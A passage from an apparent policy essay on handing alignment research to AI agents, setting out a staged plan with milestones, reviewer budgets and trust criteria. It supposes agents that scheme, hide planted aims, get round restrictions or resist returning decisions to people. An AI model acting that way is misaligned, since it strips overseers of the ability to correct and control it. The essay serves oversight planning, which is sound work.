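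Anthropic has made progress on some of this. In October, it reported a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from the expected set of weights. A related security measure had already caught one harmless glitch. But Anthropic's broadest security goal isn't due until July 2027, so the systems could arrive before those protections are in place. The list also covers the conditions around automated research more than the research itself. It doesn't state which alignment tasks the agents will do or what they must demonstrate first.

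Researchers at Anthropic wrote in 2025 that, ideally, people would understand alignment thoroughly before they had to rely on such capable models. But Anthropic's alignment team thought it "unlikely that we'll succeed to an adequate degree in time".

OpenAI gave the March 2028 date in its October 2025 livestream. According to The Information, Pachocki predicted that OpenAI would then have systems capable of more advanced research than an intern's. OpenAI now describes the goal as an automated AI researcher "that can work under human supervision" on deep learning and alignment. That sounds like the whole-projects level, well short of a handoff. OpenAI reports strong progress, but its September post gives no test for success, so OpenAI may judge its own success, as it did with the research intern.

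In the same post, OpenAI writes that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace", that rapid self-improvement isn't necessarily an outcome it should pursue, and that it will slow or stop work it can't safeguard. It also wants the law to require companies to track their progress towards self-improvement publicly. Kahn reports that at about the same time, Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. But OpenAI has set a date for the researcher without setting one for the evidence that would justify trusting it. It could fix this by committing to an alignment result for the same month.

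### A specimen plan

The plan below is for a developer in late 2026. The developer moves to the next column only when its agents have passed that column's test and it has met the current column's milestone. The handoff column is an exception because its test detects a handoff that has already happened, so the developer must meet that column's trust criterion before entering it.

Entries marked E rest on published evidence, and entries marked P are proposals. The exact numbers are mostly judgment, even in E entries.

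| | Assistant | Assigned tasks | Whole projects | Handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks handed over | Coding, debugging, searching the literature (E) | Repairing known failures, running scored experiments (E) | Empirical projects from start to finish, though people approve the question and the measure of success (P) | Choosing research, judging evidence about successors, planning their training (P) |
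| Milestone | Agents complete half of 50 scored tasks; probably met (E) | By September 2027, agents meet the sample milestones for repairs, planted errors and hidden aims (P) | By March 2028, agents choose projects and design tests as well as experienced researchers (P) | Every six months, the developer finds at least as large a share of planted aims in its newest model as in the last one (P) |
| Resources | 6 percent of research compute, Anthropic's share for safety in one week of July 2026 (E) | 10 percent of research compute; four reviewer-hours per result (P) | 20 percent of research compute; 20 reviewer-hours per project; 12 weeks of delay (P) | Half of research compute; a three-month lead or an agreement with competitors (P) |
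| Trust criterion | A person checks everything before using it (E) | The result holds on new data, and another team confirms it with a different company's model (E) | The same for experiments; for conceptual work, reviewers must first find 80 percent of planted errors and 60 percent of omissions (P) | Outside tests find no scheming, and agents match top experts on conceptual work (P) |
| Trigger and consequence | Agents pass the assigned-tasks test: the developer logs all their work and appoints an evaluator (P) | An agent gets round a restriction: its runs stop until the developer has explained why and tested a repair (E) | Agents pass the whole-projects test but reviewers miss their marks: no larger training run (P) | Any sign of scheming, or a missed milestone: people take back every decision (P) |
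| Reviewer | Another team in the company (P) | An outside evaluator who sets secret tests and reads the logs (E) | An embedded reviewer with a two-year appointment (P) | A public body that can order a delay (P) |

The remaining element, rules for changing the plan, is the same at every level and can follow the sample rules given earlier. It would help to add a rule that nobody may change a level's test in the six months before the evaluator runs it. Otherwise a developer that wanted to avoid the next level's duties could make the test harder just as its agents were about to pass.

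For assigned tasks, the developer can learn from Anthropic's repair experiments, studies of planted errors, and the warnings that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face break-in. Every entry for whole projects and for handoff is a proposal that lacks such evidence. The developer should expect to revise those entries, and should run the missing experiments before it reaches those levels.

The handoff has no date, because promising one would put the developer under pressure to find its agents trustworthy by then. The consequence in that column is the least reliable in the table, since people may be unable to take back decisions from agents that resist returning them. Safety therefore depends mostly on the trust criterion, which the developer has to meet before the handoff.

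### If whole projects arrive before trust

The hardest case for the plan is one where agents can run whole projects before anyone can trust their conceptual work. Suppose that in March 2028 the agents pass the whole-projects test, but reviewers find only 65 percent of the errors planted in conceptual arguments and 40 percent of the omissions. They need to find 80 percent of the errors and 60 percent of the omissions.

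Under the specimen plan, agents may run empirical projects and write proofs, but their conceptual work can't count as evidence that a model is safe. The developer also can't start a larger training run, and it starts using its 12 weeks of delay.

Conceptual work is hard to keep separate in practice. An agent studying honesty has to decide what counts as a lie, which models to compare and what the results imply for larger ones. Suppose each project contains ten such judgments and a person needs two hours to check each one. If agents complete 500 projects a month, checking them takes 10,000 hours, which requires more than 60 full-time reviewers. A developer with 15 reviewers, each working 160 hours a month, can check only 120 projects in that time. It should limit its agents to that number, even if most of its alignment chips sit idle or go to simpler tasks with a clear score.

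The developer could also have the agents work on improving the reviews. For example, they could plant thousands of omissions in old safety arguments and test which methods help people notice them. Suppose human researchers alone would need a year to bring the reviews up to standard, and agents triple their speed, roughly the average speedup forecast in the AI 2040 roadmap once AI research labour has sped up more than threefold. The work would take about 17 weeks, so the 12-week budget would run out with nearly a third of it left. The plan would require the developer to keep waiting.

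If a competitor is three months behind, some people would argue for handing off to agents early, because waiting may be dangerous too. To deal with a reckless competitor, the developer might need extremely powerful AI, and building that safely might take 25 to 125 years of research at the human pace. To finish in three months, agents would have to work 100 to 500 times as fast as people, which they couldn't do if they had to explain every step. Handing off to agents that might be misaligned could then be less risky than letting the competitor go first.

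This argument could be right in an emergency, but it assumes that the agents reason about conceptual questions at least as well as people do, and the failed reviews mean that nobody knows whether they can. The strict escape clause described earlier should therefore apply, and the developer should also have to announce that it is relying on research that failed the developer's own trust criterion.

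Governments and competitors would learn from that announcement that a handoff was close while they could still respond, though it wouldn't make the agents safer. Clymer would choose a coordinated pause whenever one was plausible, and the developer should spend its 12 weeks trying to arrange one.
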